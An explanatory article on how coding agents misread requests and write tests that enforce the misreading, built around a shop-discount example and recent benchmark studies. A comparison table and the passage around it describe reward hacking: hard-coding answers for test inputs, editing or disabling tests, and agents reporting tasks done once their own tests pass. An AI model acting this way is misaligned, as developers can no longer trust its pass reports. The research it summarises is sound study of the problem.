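# Hidden specification drift when AI systems write both the implementation and the acceptance criteria

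## How a misreading can pass every test

A coding agent is a large language model that uses files, a terminal and other tools to carry out a programming task from start to finish. A developer types a request in ordinary language. The agent reads the existing code, writes new code, runs it, fixes what fails and reports that the work is done. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples.

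The agent usually writes tests along with the program. A test is a short piece of code that runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. Tests often serve as the acceptance criteria, the conditions under which the work counts as done. An agent that writes both the program and the tests can misunderstand a request and carry the same mistake into both. The tests then pass because they expect the program's wrong behavior. "Hidden specification drift" is a descriptive label, not an established term, for the resulting gap between what the person wanted and what the criteria require. Researchers study the problem under several other names.

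### From intent to a pass report

The chain starts with the person's intent, including whatever they would never think to write down. They put some of it into a written request. The agent interprets the request, writes code and tests from that interpretation, runs the tests and reports the result.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) assigns symbols to the links: R for what the person requires, S for the written specification, Ŝ for the agent's interpretation of S, P for the program, and T for the agent's own tests. The agent revises until P passes T and any tests it received at the start. If Ŝ differs from S, P and T can agree with each other while both disagree with S, because both come from Ŝ. More rounds of testing and repair don't help, because each round only compares one product of Ŝ with another.

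Ordinary requests can easily be misread. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, wrote that requirements sometimes contain plain omissions but more often contain "ambiguities which look definitive", which people discover only much later. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of removing the duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A typical model keeps one copy, so a user who wanted the other result gets code that works but does something else.

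An agent can misread a request without disobeying an explicit instruction. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, separates misreading the developer's intent from violating an explicit constraint. In its example of a misreading, an agent takes "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages.

### The €105 order

An online shop gives its agent this request: "Members get 10% off orders over €100; coupons also apply." This seemingly complete request doesn't specify whether an order has to exceed €100 before or after the coupon is applied.

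Take a member with €105 of goods and a €10 coupon. The shop means the threshold to apply before the coupon. The order is over €100, so the member qualifies, and the price is (105 − 10) × 0.9 = €85.50. The agent subtracts the coupon first, gets €95, finds that this is not over €100, and charges €95.00. Then it writes a test:

```
def price(cart, coupon, member):
    total = cart - coupon
    if member and total > 100:
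        total = total * 0.9
    return total

def test_member_with_coupon():
    assert price(105, 10, member=True) == 95.00
```

The shop's version differs by one word: `cart > 100` where the agent wrote `total > 100`. (The request also leaves open whether the 10% comes off before the coupon does, which would make the price €84.50. The agent happens to get that part right.)

The two readings give the same price on most orders. With the same coupon, a €200 cart costs €171 under either reading, and an €80 cart costs €70. The readings differ only when the cart exceeds €100 by no more than the coupon's value, which here means carts over €100 and up to €110. Somebody who tries the checkout page with a few typical carts will probably see nothing wrong.

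The usual ways of checking a test suite also fail to reveal the misreading. Rerunning the suite after later changes produces a pass as long as the code still charges €95.00. Coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute, reaches 100% once the agent adds a second test, such as one that expects a price of €180 for a €200 cart without a coupon. Mutation testing is a stricter check in which a tool makes small deliberate changes to the program and counts how many cause a test to fail. But one possible change replaces `total > 100` with `cart > 100`, which is the rule the shop wanted. The price becomes €85.50, the test fails, and the tool counts the change as a bug the suite caught. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) makes the general point that mutation scores relate tests only to the program, so a suite can reach a complete score while asserting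 the wrong business rule.

A second model could review the work, but if it relies on the test to learn the rule, it will find that the code and test agree. Reviewers do poorly even without relying on the test this way. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that coding agents were right 53% of the time when judging finished implementations. The paper also found that agents declare a request done once their own tests pass, even if those tests missed a mistake.

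The test also makes the mistake harder to fix. If a developer notices the overcharge and corrects the line, the suite raises a false alarm, failing correct code because the test expects the wrong result. *TDD-Agent* (2026), a study of agents that write tests as they code, describes how an agent has to decide whether the code or the test is at fault, and may "fix" correct code to satisfy a mistaken test. In the shop's case, that would put the overcharge back.

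### Where the right answer comes from

Testers call the source of the number 95.00 the test oracle, a term that first appeared in work by William Howden in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. Inputs are comparatively easy to generate, since a tool can produce a million carts overnight, but it is harder to know what each cart should cost.

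In their survey, Barr and colleagues compare a real oracle, D, with an imaginary one, the "ground truth" G, which always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is right, meaning D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts everything that is right, meaning G(a) ⇒ D(a). The agent's single assertion is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts the wrong amount, €95.00, and rejects the right one, €85.50.

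The survey sorts 694 publications by where the oracle comes from, which helps show whether the shop could have found a better one. The largest group, 317, takes the oracle from a formal specification, but the shop has only one sentence of English. Another 245 derive it from other material, such as an earlier version of the program. The discount is new, so it has no earlier version, though a well-chosen general rule about prices would expose the error. A further 76 rely on obvious signs of failure such as a crash, but overcharging a customer doesn't cause one. The last 56 deal with cases where there is no automatic oracle. The remaining source is then a person, who may know about expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

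Lahiri takes a different approach but also turns to the user, arguing that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct. He also counts the expected output of a single test as a small formal specification. On that view, when the agent wrote 95.00 to check its work, it also set part of the shop's pricing policy, which nobody at the shop approved.

### Verification and validation

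Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that software meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets the real need. Boehm's 1984 formulation, quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, is "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Boehm had already argued in *Software Engineering* (1979) that an engineer who accepts an arbitrary specification and turns it into a correct program has not met the full responsibility of the job, because developing an appropriate specification is part of that job.

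The agent's pass report is a verification result, but it shows only that the program meets criteria the agent wrote. It is arguable whether the program meets the shop's sentence, which permits both readings. Sion and April distinguish the gap between what the person requires (R) and the written specification (S) from the gap between S and the program (P). If the shop had written "orders over €100 before coupons", the agent's code would clearly violate S, and a tester working from that sentence alone could catch the error. With the shop's actual sentence, an independent tester would also have to guess, or ask what the shop meant.

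Independence is the traditional safeguard for critical software. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies Press chapter by a committee that examined the Space Shuttle's flight software, says that an independent team must form its own understanding of the problem without influence from the developers. An agent that tests its own code can't meet that condition. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), such tests confirm that the program does what the model expected, which may not be what the world requires.

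### What researchers call it

The terms in current use overlap but differ in meaning. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studies "error propagation", in which faults in generated code reappear in the tests that the same model writes afterwards, because the faulty code is in the model's context and influences the tests. In the discount example, the misreading comes before both the code and the tests, so writing the test first would not necessarily have helped.

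*DevIntent* (2026) uses "intent violation" for code that legitimately passes valid tests but breaks something the developer assumed and never stated. Those tests are incomplete, whereas the agent's €95.00 test is wrong, and studies don't always separate the two faults. *TDD-Agent* uses "matched failure" for code that passes the agent's own tests but fails the project's withheld ones, which either fault could cause. Sion and April did separate them in their own experiment, and found only incomplete tests. Across 15 runs on three small services, the agent's programs passed every hidden test, but its own tests missed some of the faults planted in altered copies of the services. Their argument about shared misreadings therefore rests on reasoning and on other people's results, though they suspect that a strong model and precise specifications may have suppressed such misreadings in their experiment.

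*The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) describes an "Oracle Tautology", where the same model, or a similar one, generates a program and then judges it correct. The paper proposes grounding the judgement in deterministic execution instead of a model's opinion. This addresses a reviewer that approves its own flawed logic, but not the misread discount. The €95.00 test runs deterministically and passes every time because its expected value came from the misreading.

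### Misreading, exploiting and altering

People often confuse a shared misreading with two other ways an agent can pass tests without doing the job. For both, suppose the shop itself wrote the test, which expects €85.50.

| What the agent does | In the discount example | Does it involve a misreading? | What trace does it leave? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreads the request and encodes the misreading in its own criteria | The code charges €95.00 and the agent's test expects €95.00 | Yes | No sign of tampering; code and test both look normal |
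| Exploits weak criteria that someone else wrote | The code returns €85.50 for a €105 cart with a €10 coupon, and ignores the rule otherwise | No | Odd code, such as a special case for the test's input |
| Alters the criteria | The agent changes €85.50 to €95.00 in the shop's test, or disables the test | Not necessarily | An edit to the test, which a comparison with the original file exposes |

Exploiting and altering tests are usually called reward hacking, or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines this as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, often one that exposes a mismatch between the stated objective and what its designers intended. A shared misreading also involves a mismatch, so the definition alone doesn't distinguish it from reward hacking, but more tests would. If the agent wrote fifty more tests from its own reading of the discount, its code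 would pass them all. Code with a special case for one cart would fail as soon as a test used a different cart on which the shortcut gives the wrong price.

Researchers can classify this behaviour by the traces it leaves. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classes changes to tests, expected outputs or skip markers as "test-oracle tampering", and code that fits only the visible tests' inputs or expected strings as "visible-test overfitting". *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, likewise distinguishes hard-coded answers from modified test files. A pass report alone shows neither, but someone who reads the code or the file history can find evidence of them.

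Misreading the rule and altering the test overlap in one case. An agent that sincerely believes the threshold applies after the coupon may come across a shop test that requires €85.50, conclude that the test is mistaken, and "correct" it to €95.00. A reviewer can still see that edit and question it. When the agent writes the test from scratch, there is no earlier figure to compare. A shop manager who read the €95.00 in the test file might object immediately, but a reviewer who doesn't know the shop's rule has no reason to.

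## Where the misreading enters between request and criteria

The agent in the discount example made its mistake before it wrote any code, when it turned one English sentence into a pricing rule. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system should do, covered this step long before coding agents existed.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

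In their influential paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separate the machine, which is the computer system to be built, from its environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page, which follows their paper, defines the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project. Requirements are entirely about the environment. For example, "Members who order more than €100 of goods pay 10% less" is a statement about people and money, and a shopkeeper who had never seen a computer would understand it.

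A specification covers only the boundary where machine and environment meet: what reaches the machine, and what the machine must do in response. For the shop, it would define the amount to charge for any given cart total, coupon value and membership status. Domain knowledge connects the two. It consists of facts about the environment that hold whether or not anyone builds the machine. With R for the requirements and S for the specification, as before, and K for the domain knowledge, the relationship is:

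S, K ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "is enough to prove". Requirements engineers call the reasoning from S and K to R a satisfaction argument. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* treats questioning the assumptions as part of the same work.

K matters because a program can meet its specification and still not do what the shop wants. Suppose a developer corrects the misread line so that the function compares `cart` with 100. The function now gives the right price only if `cart` holds the price of the goods alone. If the checkout page first adds €5 for delivery, the function receives €103 for a €98 order and applies a discount the shop never meant to give. Tests of the function can't reveal this, because whoever writes them sets `cart` by hand and assumes it excludes delivery.

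An agent that writes acceptance criteria is writing part of S. It starts from a request that states a fragment of R, and most of K is in the heads of the people at the shop. *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, describes a similar mismatch in which users describe what they see on the screen while agents work from the code. A human developer would fill the gap with domain knowledge and conversation, as Lahiri points out, whereas a language model fills it with patterns from its training data.

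### What the agent has to guess

"Orders over €100" is an ambiguous term, and the agent's wrong guess about it produced the wrong test.

The assumption about the delivery charge is unstated. It affects the tests through the inputs the agent chooses, but it does not appear in any assertion. A reviewer could agree with every expected price in the file and still miss the problem.

The request also doesn't cover orders worth less than the coupon. For €5 of goods and a €10 coupon, the agent's function returns −€5.00. If the agent overlooks this case, it writes no test for it and the criteria are incomplete. Otherwise, it has to invent a policy, such as charging nothing or refusing the coupon.

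Daniel Berry's lecture slides *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It* similarly divide faulty behaviour into two kinds. Either the requirements call for it, because somebody misunderstood or misstated the situation, or nobody mentioned the situation and the program does something unplanned. The slides attribute 50–60% of all software defects to the requirements phase and only 10–20% to implementation. Those figures come from software that people wrote, so they don't transfer directly to agents, but they show that the problem predates them.

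Zhou, Chong and colleagues estimated how much ordinary requests leave out. Their benchmark, *SWE-RPG* (2026), contains 163 bug reports and feature requests from 31 software projects. They first interviewed ten experienced engineers about what developers need to know before they start. They then compared each request with the code the project's developers eventually accepted, and listed whatever mattered to the implementation but wasn't fully stated in the request. The requests averaged 301 words but still had an average of 4.5 such gaps.

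In one of these requests, a user of the data-cleaning tool OpenRefine reports that importing a tab-separated file strips spaces from the ends of values, even with trimming switched off. The report doesn't mention comma-separated files. The accepted fix had to leave their import behavior unchanged, but an agent could easily change it for both formats.

Only about 1.8 of the 4.5 omitted points concern what the software should do or what a business term means. The rest concern technical context, interfaces, code structure and data structures, which the requester may never have had an opinion about.

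### Measuring violations of unstated intent

Susana Haing, Natan Vidra and Spurthi Setty tested what happens when a model has to fill such gaps and the tests don't cover them. For *DevIntent* (August 2026) they took 49 problems from HumanEval+, a public collection of small Python exercises. They wrote a complete prompt for each problem, then deleted some of its constraints to make an ambiguous one. A single stated test checks only what the shortened prompt still asks for, and up to three hidden tests check the deleted constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions per problem. (The paper says the models also saw the stated test, although the prompt template in its appendix contains only the shortened prompt.)

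One shortened prompt requests the unique elements in a list but omits the complete version's requirement that they be in ascending order. The stated test uses the list [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6], which is already in order, so code that never sorts passes. For both models, every solution that passed the stated test failed the hidden test, which uses an unordered list.

Even researchers who knew exactly what they wanted had faulty tests for 11 of the 49 problems in the first version of the benchmark. Some stated tests accidentally required a deleted constraint, and one test expected the wrong median. The final hidden tests all accept a known correct solution.

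The Intent Violation Rate is

IVR = n_violating / n_stated passed

where the denominator counts the solutions that pass the stated test and the numerator counts those among them that fail at least one hidden test. Claude's solutions passed the stated test 94.3% of the time and GPT-4.1's 92.7%. The violation rates were 54.5% and 63.5%.

To get those two rates, Haing, Vidra and Setty calculated a rate for each problem and then averaged the rates over the problems where at least one solution passed the stated test, 47 for Claude and 46 for GPT-4.1. The paper's abstract describes the results as shares of problems, and the formula suggests shares of solutions, but strictly they are neither. Pooling all the solutions makes little difference, giving 128 violations out of 231 for Claude (55.4%) and 143 out of 227 for GPT-4.1 (63.0%). The small number of problems is a bigger limitation. The 95% confidence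 intervals run from 40% to 68% for Claude and from 50% to 77% for GPT-4.1, so the results don't show which model does better.

The violations were also far from random:

| Passing solutions that violated intent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 25 problems | 27 problems |
| Some of them | 2 problems | 4 problems |
| None of them | 20 problems | 15 problems |

If each Claude solution had violated intent independently with a probability of 54.5%, all five would have agreed on only about 7% of problems, or three or four of the 47. They agreed on 45. The likely explanation is that a model has a default reading of each prompt and returns to it every time. That default satisfies the deleted constraint on some problems and violates it on others. Another problem asks for the prime factors of a number, and again the deleted constraint is ascending order. No solution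 violated it, because the usual method finds the small factors first, whether or not the prompt asks for that order.

Asking the same model for another attempt would therefore rarely have exposed a violation. Switching to the other model wouldn't have helped much either, because on all 25 problems where every passing Claude solution violated intent, every passing GPT-4.1 solution did too.

### Whose fault is an unstated wish?

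Some of the deleted constraints are impossible to guess. One shortened prompt specifies a function that swaps the case of each letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The complete version adds that a string with no letters should be reversed, so "1234" becomes "4321". Even a careful human programmer would fail that hidden test, since the shortened prompt implies that "1234" should stay unchanged. Another problem requires sorting a list in descending order, but only if the sum of its first and last elements is even.

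It seems unfair to blame a model for missing these constraints, and the violation rate depends heavily on how many of them a benchmark contains. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build projects from incomplete requests, raises the same concern that a failure may come from an ambiguous or infeasible prompt rather than a limitation of the agent. Haing, Vidra and Setty accept much of this. In their study, a single person decided what counted as the intent behind each problem, and they present the violation rate as a relative diagnostic, not an absolute measure of correctness.

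The 54.5% figure is therefore a poor measure of the model's ability and a poor estimate of how often coding agents misread real requests. But the objection doesn't make the pass report any less misleading. A user who sees that the tests passed will tend to conclude that the code does what they wanted. On these problems that conclusion was wrong more than half the time, including when nobody could have guessed the missing constraint.

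The objection is also weaker for the discount example. The case-swapping prompt has one natural reading, so it gives an agent no reason to ask a question. The shop's sentence has two, which an agent could find by working out the price of a €105 order with a coupon. The agent can hardly be blamed for not knowing which one the shop meant, but it could have reported that it was guessing.

### Misread requirements in whole applications

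The *DevIntent* problems are single functions, and the models didn't write the tests. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) covers larger projects. It asked nine models to build or extend web applications from documents that described what users should be able to do and left the technical choices open. An automated evaluator operated each application through a browser, as a user would. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, produced a fully correct result on the first try 46% and 42% of the time.

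The *ViBench* team also analysed why applications failed. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) later ran property-based tests on applications from the benchmark. Their paper, *Spec-Driven PBT*, reports that the *ViBench* analysis attributed a substantial proportion of failures to omitted or misunderstood requirements rather than implementation mistakes, but it gives no percentage. It adds that code with these defects runs, passes the tests created alongside it and looks plausible when examined on its own. Pashootan Vaezipoor is an author of both papers, so the summary is well informed but not independent.

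Shukla and colleagues describe the *ViBench* requirements documents as thorough, so when the agents failed, they had often dropped or misunderstood something written down. A separate tester who read the document could catch that, unlike in *DevIntent*, where the prompt itself lacked the constraint.

Models have since become much better at following such documents. Vaezipoor's *Vibe Check* reports that by May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5% when building 24 applications from scratch. (Vaezipoor works for Georgian, an investor in Replit, which developed the benchmark with Georgian.) The task set had changed, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the improvement is large. It shows progress on thorough documents, not on one-sentence requests like the shop's.

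Newer agents still have trouble with requests that leave more out. Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with six recent models on their 163 tasks, and the agents solved 31.5% on average. In most of the 18 combinations of agent and model, the most common type of failure was failing to recover the implicit requirements, which accounted for between 24.5% and 46.0% of all runs. Another model classified the failures, and it agreed with human reviewers on 46 of the 50 sampled. It was told to assign each failure to the earliest stage where the run went wrong, so runs with several mistakes were more likely to be counted as requirements failures.

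*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a misreading in a small application. Three coding systems built a scheduler for workshop speakers, with the rule that a speaker could occupy only one slot. A later prompt allowed several speakers in the same slot. The two rules are compatible, since a slot can hold three people who each appear only once. All three systems dropped the original rule anyway, and the interface kept working normally.

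The researchers noticed because they had written down their expectations before generating any code, which an ordinary user may not have done. DAPLab's *Why vibe coding fails and how to fix it* (2026) examined agents including Cline, Cursor and Replit, and found that errors in business logic and error handling were the most serious and common problems. These errors were often silent, so the application appeared to run properly but didn't do what the user had asked.

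### Do agents notice that a request is ambiguous?

An agent that noticed the two readings of the discount rule could ask the shop which one it meant. According to *DevIntent*, models rarely ask by default. It cites *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark that makes clear programming problems ambiguous by deleting constraints or replacing precise words with vague ones such as "special number". Test pass rates fell by about 80% on the ambiguous versions.

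Detecting ambiguity automatically is difficult too. *CONTRA* (2026) compares several methods for deciding when a coding agent should ask a question. Methods that leave the decision to the model often miss necessary questions. ClarifyGPT, a method from 2024, instead generates several programs from the same request and asks a question when they behave differently, but many of its questions are unnecessary. The *DevIntent* results suggest that it could also miss important ones. If a model defaults to the same reading every time, its programs may all behave the same way, and ClarifyGPT would then not ask a question.

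*CONTRA* reverses the order. It first proposes questions, then generates programs under different answers and checks whether they behave differently. For the discount, it might ask whether the threshold applies before or after the coupon. The two answers give different prices for the €105 order, so the question is worth asking. On all four coding agents tested, this method had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones. It still depends on the model proposing the right question.

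*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. Its 100 tasks are built from real freelance jobs on Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, a second model that has the full requirements, with no fixed limit on the number of questions. The agent chooses when to stop asking and then has to build the software without further help.

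Li and colleagues ran two of the models under three conditions and counted the tasks on which the finished software passed every acceptance test:

| Model | No questions allowed | Questions allowed | Full requirements given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The first column probably exaggerates the effect of misreading. The acceptance tests depend on details such as how to start the program and how to format its output, and an agent that can't ask may get these wrong even if it understands the client's business perfectly. The difference between the last two columns is more informative. GPT-5.6 Luna could have asked about anything the client knew, yet it passed 26 percentage points fewer tasks than when it had the full requirements from the start. It must have stopped asking too early, misunderstood some answers, or lost track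 of them while building.

Misunderstanding accounts for some of the loss. In a separate run, Li and colleagues quizzed each agent on what the client wanted. Across nine models, agents answered incorrectly on 2.8–6.4% of the requirements that the initial request had left out but the client had since fully explained. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its code passed the matching tests 86–91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34–68% when the explanation was wrong.

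These agents had explicit instructions to clarify critical details before starting, and the prompt in *ClarEval* also tells the model to ask when a task is ambiguous. Neither result shows how often an agent would ask without being told to. It would probably ask less often, particularly when a request seems as complete as the shop's.

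## How existing code shapes the tests written after it

Agents often write tests after the code, with the code still in the conversation. A fault in the code can then reach the tests even if the agent understood the request. Suppose the agent knew that the €100 threshold applies before the coupon, but typed `total` where it meant `cart`. A tester who had only the shop's rule would calculate a price of €85.50 for the €105 order. A model that also sees the function may trace what it does, get €95.00 and record that as the expected price.

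### Tests written with and without the code in view

Konstantinou and colleagues measured this effect with five models. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task in three public collections of Python exercises. HumanEval+ has 164 tasks, MBPP has 974 introductory ones, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 harder ones that use 139 libraries. Every task comes with a reference implementation, trusted to be correct, and reference tests.

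The researchers kept only programs that ran without crashing but gave at least one wrong output. They dropped any program that failed more than half of the reference tests, then chose the one that failed the fewest for each task. The remaining faults show up on relatively few inputs, like a discount that goes wrong only for carts between €100 and €110.

The models then wrote tests in fresh sessions, working from the task description alone, the faulty code alone, or both. Another condition imitated an ordinary coding session, with a conversation history that showed the model writing the faulty program before the user asked for tests. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference implementation. The models could repair tests that didn't compile, but they did not change failing tests, since a failure might mean the test had found the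 fault.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation. Adding the code to the description in a fresh session lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points on average. Tests based on both the code and the description detected only 1.9 points more than tests based on the code alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any model.

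Three common prompting techniques didn't close the gap. One asks the model to summarize the code before testing it. Chain-of-thought prompting asks it to reason about the expected behavior first, and chain-of-verification asks it to question and correct its first draft. The table gives the number of percentage points by which each approach fell short of the description alone:

| Model | Code added | Summary | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification | Code in conversation |
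| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| Average | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

(The paper's own averages for chain-of-thought and for code in the conversation are 13.4 and 11.7, about a point lower than its per-model figures imply.)

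A description derived from faulty code may still sometimes help. In one example from *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), a model generates a docstring, a short explanation of what a function is for, from the faulty code and, given that docstring, writes a test that catches the bug. Perhaps a statement of purpose leaves out the faulty detail that a summary of the code would repeat, but one example can't establish that.

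### Why the gap arises

Konstantinou and colleagues attribute the gap to the faulty code in the model's context, because a language model generates each piece of text based on what came before it. They also suggest that a model brings similar assumptions to the code and the tests. The same model writes the tests with and without the code, so their comparison isolates the influence of the context. Shared assumptions could affect both conditions, and may explain some of the 75% of faults missed by the tests written from the description alone.

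*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. One of the library's functions should return "true" if two pieces of text have the same contents, but a past version wrongly returned "false" when Java stored the two texts as different types. Given the corrected function, a model wrote a test expecting "true" for two copies of "abc" stored as different types. Given the faulty function and the same instructions, it wrote a test expecting "false".

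Konstantinou and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations of the gap, but neither the number of tests nor line coverage accounts for it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the larger set detected fewer faults. Line coverage was between 95% and 99% for every model, whether the tests came from the description, from the description and the code, or from the simulated coding session.

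The remaining candidate was fault triggering. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and the reference implementation give different outputs on its input, whatever output the test expects. The agent's €105 test triggers the discount fault because the agent's function returns €95.00 and the correct one returns €85.50. But the test doesn't detect the fault, because it expects €95.00. Description-only tests often had the lowest triggering rate, even though they detected the most faults. This suggests that models that had seen the code chose suitable inputs but wrote the wrong expected values, although the study didn't measure the correctness of those values directly.

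The researchers also tried three sets of deliberately weakened MBPP descriptions, some with missing details and some with vague wording. Tests based on these alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests based on the original description and the code. However, MBPP dates from 2021, so models may remember its tasks well enough to fill in the gaps. They can't do that with a shop's private pricing rule. If the agent's default reading of the discount sentence is wrong, a fresh session with the same sentence may well produce the same €95.00.

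The overall detection rates are a poor guide to how many faults agents miss in practice, because the tasks are small and self-contained and none of the five models is its developer's most capable. The filter also removed the easiest faults. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), which didn't select faults in this way, tests written from faulty HumanEval solutions detected 58.8% to 61.2% of the bugs, and the rate rose slightly as the faulty code came closer to a correct solution.

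A more important limit is that Konstantinou and colleagues tested only faulty programs. An agent doesn't know in advance whether its code is correct. If the code is correct, seeing it may help the model use the right functions and work out exact values. The study shows how much worse tests get when the model sees faulty code, but not whether hiding the code would improve an agent's tests overall.

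### Tests that protect a fault

Some test-generation tools make the problem worse by keeping only tests that pass. Developers use these tools for regression testing, which checks that later changes don't break existing behavior. A new test that fails on correct code is probably mistaken, so it makes sense to repair or discard it, but if the code is faulty, the same rule removes every test that reveals the fault.

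Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied this in 145 accepted changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries. They planted small faults in the changed code and kept only those that the project's own tests missed but another test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code, the faulty new code and a list of the differences between them. It had up to six attempts to write a test that passed and covered the changed lines. The researchers ran each test on the faulty and correct versions:

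| On the faulty code | On the correct code | What the test does | Share, by project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 8.4–16.9% |
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.4–4.8% |
| Passes | Passes | Misses the fault | 41.4–69.5% |
| Fails | Fails | Fails for some other reason | 15.9–37.0% |

The agent's €95.00 test enforces a fault, as does a generated test in an example from SciPy. The planted fault in that example reverses a check for a missing setting, so calling the function with its default settings causes an error. The test requires that error, so it passes now but will wrongly fail as soon as someone repairs the function.

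The table includes tests that reveal faults only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that still failed after the last attempt. An ordinary tool would have discarded them. The large gap between enforcing and revealing tests is therefore partly due to the instruction to make the tests pass, not just the influence of the code. The faults were also artificial, and the model had no written description of the intended change. A description might have helped, but judging by the 1.9-point difference in the other study, the benefit could be small when the model can also see the code.

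The researchers followed the enforcing tests through later changes to each project, putting the fault back into every new version unless someone had rewritten the affected code. At the end, 83–91% of the tests still enforced their faults. The developers' own tests caught the fault at some point in 36% of SciPy cases, but in only 6% of Qiskit cases and 8% of pandas cases. The simulation shows that ordinary development rarely exposes a wrong test, but it doesn't predict how long real faults last because it assumes that nobody reviews the tests or reports the bug.

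### What coverage and mutation testing measure

The agent's suite can score well on coverage and mutation testing even though it expects the wrong price. The formulas show why. With P for the program and T for the tests, as before:

line coverage = lines of P that T executes / all lines of P

mutation score = altered copies of P that fail T / all altered copies of P

Coverage and mutation testing are both useful for finding gaps in a test suite. Coverage shows which parts of the code the tests never run. Branch coverage is a variant of line coverage that counts how many outcomes of the program's decisions the tests reach. Mutation testing uses altered copies of the code, which testers call mutants, to show which changes the tests would not detect.

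But neither formula includes the price the shop wants.

Raising the mutation score can add more wrong tests. Suppose the agent's suite contains the €105 order and the €200 order without a coupon. A tool changes `total > 100` to `total >= 100`, and both tests still pass. To catch this change, the agent needs an order that comes to exactly €100 after the coupon. A €100 cart without a coupon would work, and it costs €100 under either reading. A €110 cart with a €10 coupon would also work, but the agent's code charges €100 for it, while the shop's rule gives €90. If the agent chooses that cart, the mutation score rises and the suite contains a second wrong price.

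Mutation testing also normally starts from a suite that passes on the original program. A test that expected €85.50 would fail on the agent's function, so the agent or the tool would have to exclude it before creating any mutants. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues consider mutation testing unsuitable for finding bugs already in the code.

They examined how well these scores predict the detection of real bugs, using 318 faulty Java functions and more than 100,000 tests from 11 models. When the models saw the corrected functions, models whose tests had higher average branch coverage generally caught more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 (where 1 is perfect). Mutation score predicted bug detection equally well. Among test suites from the same model, however, both relationships were weak. When the models saw the faulty functions, coverage was a poor guide to whether the tests caught the bug,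 even in comparisons between models. The scores can therefore help in choosing a model for regression testing, but they are little help in judging whether an agent's tests would expose a fault in the code it has just written.

### The quality of model-written assertions

An assertion can also be too weak to detect a wrong result. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, asked four models to test 895 complex Java functions. They then altered the functions' results and checked whether an assertion failed. The tests caught about 90% of changes to true-or-false results and 62.5% of changes to the type of error a function raised. They caught only 32.5% of one kind of change to the contents of a returned object, because many tests checked little more than whether the function had returned something. The tests also often omitted unusual inputs. For example, when a function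 accepted a number, they included a negative one only 23.8% of the time.

This study treats the existing code as correct. It classes 623 of the 14,320 generated test files as having wrong expected values, meaning values that disagree with the code. If the agent's discount function were in the benchmark, a test expecting €85.50 would be classed as having a wrong expected value.

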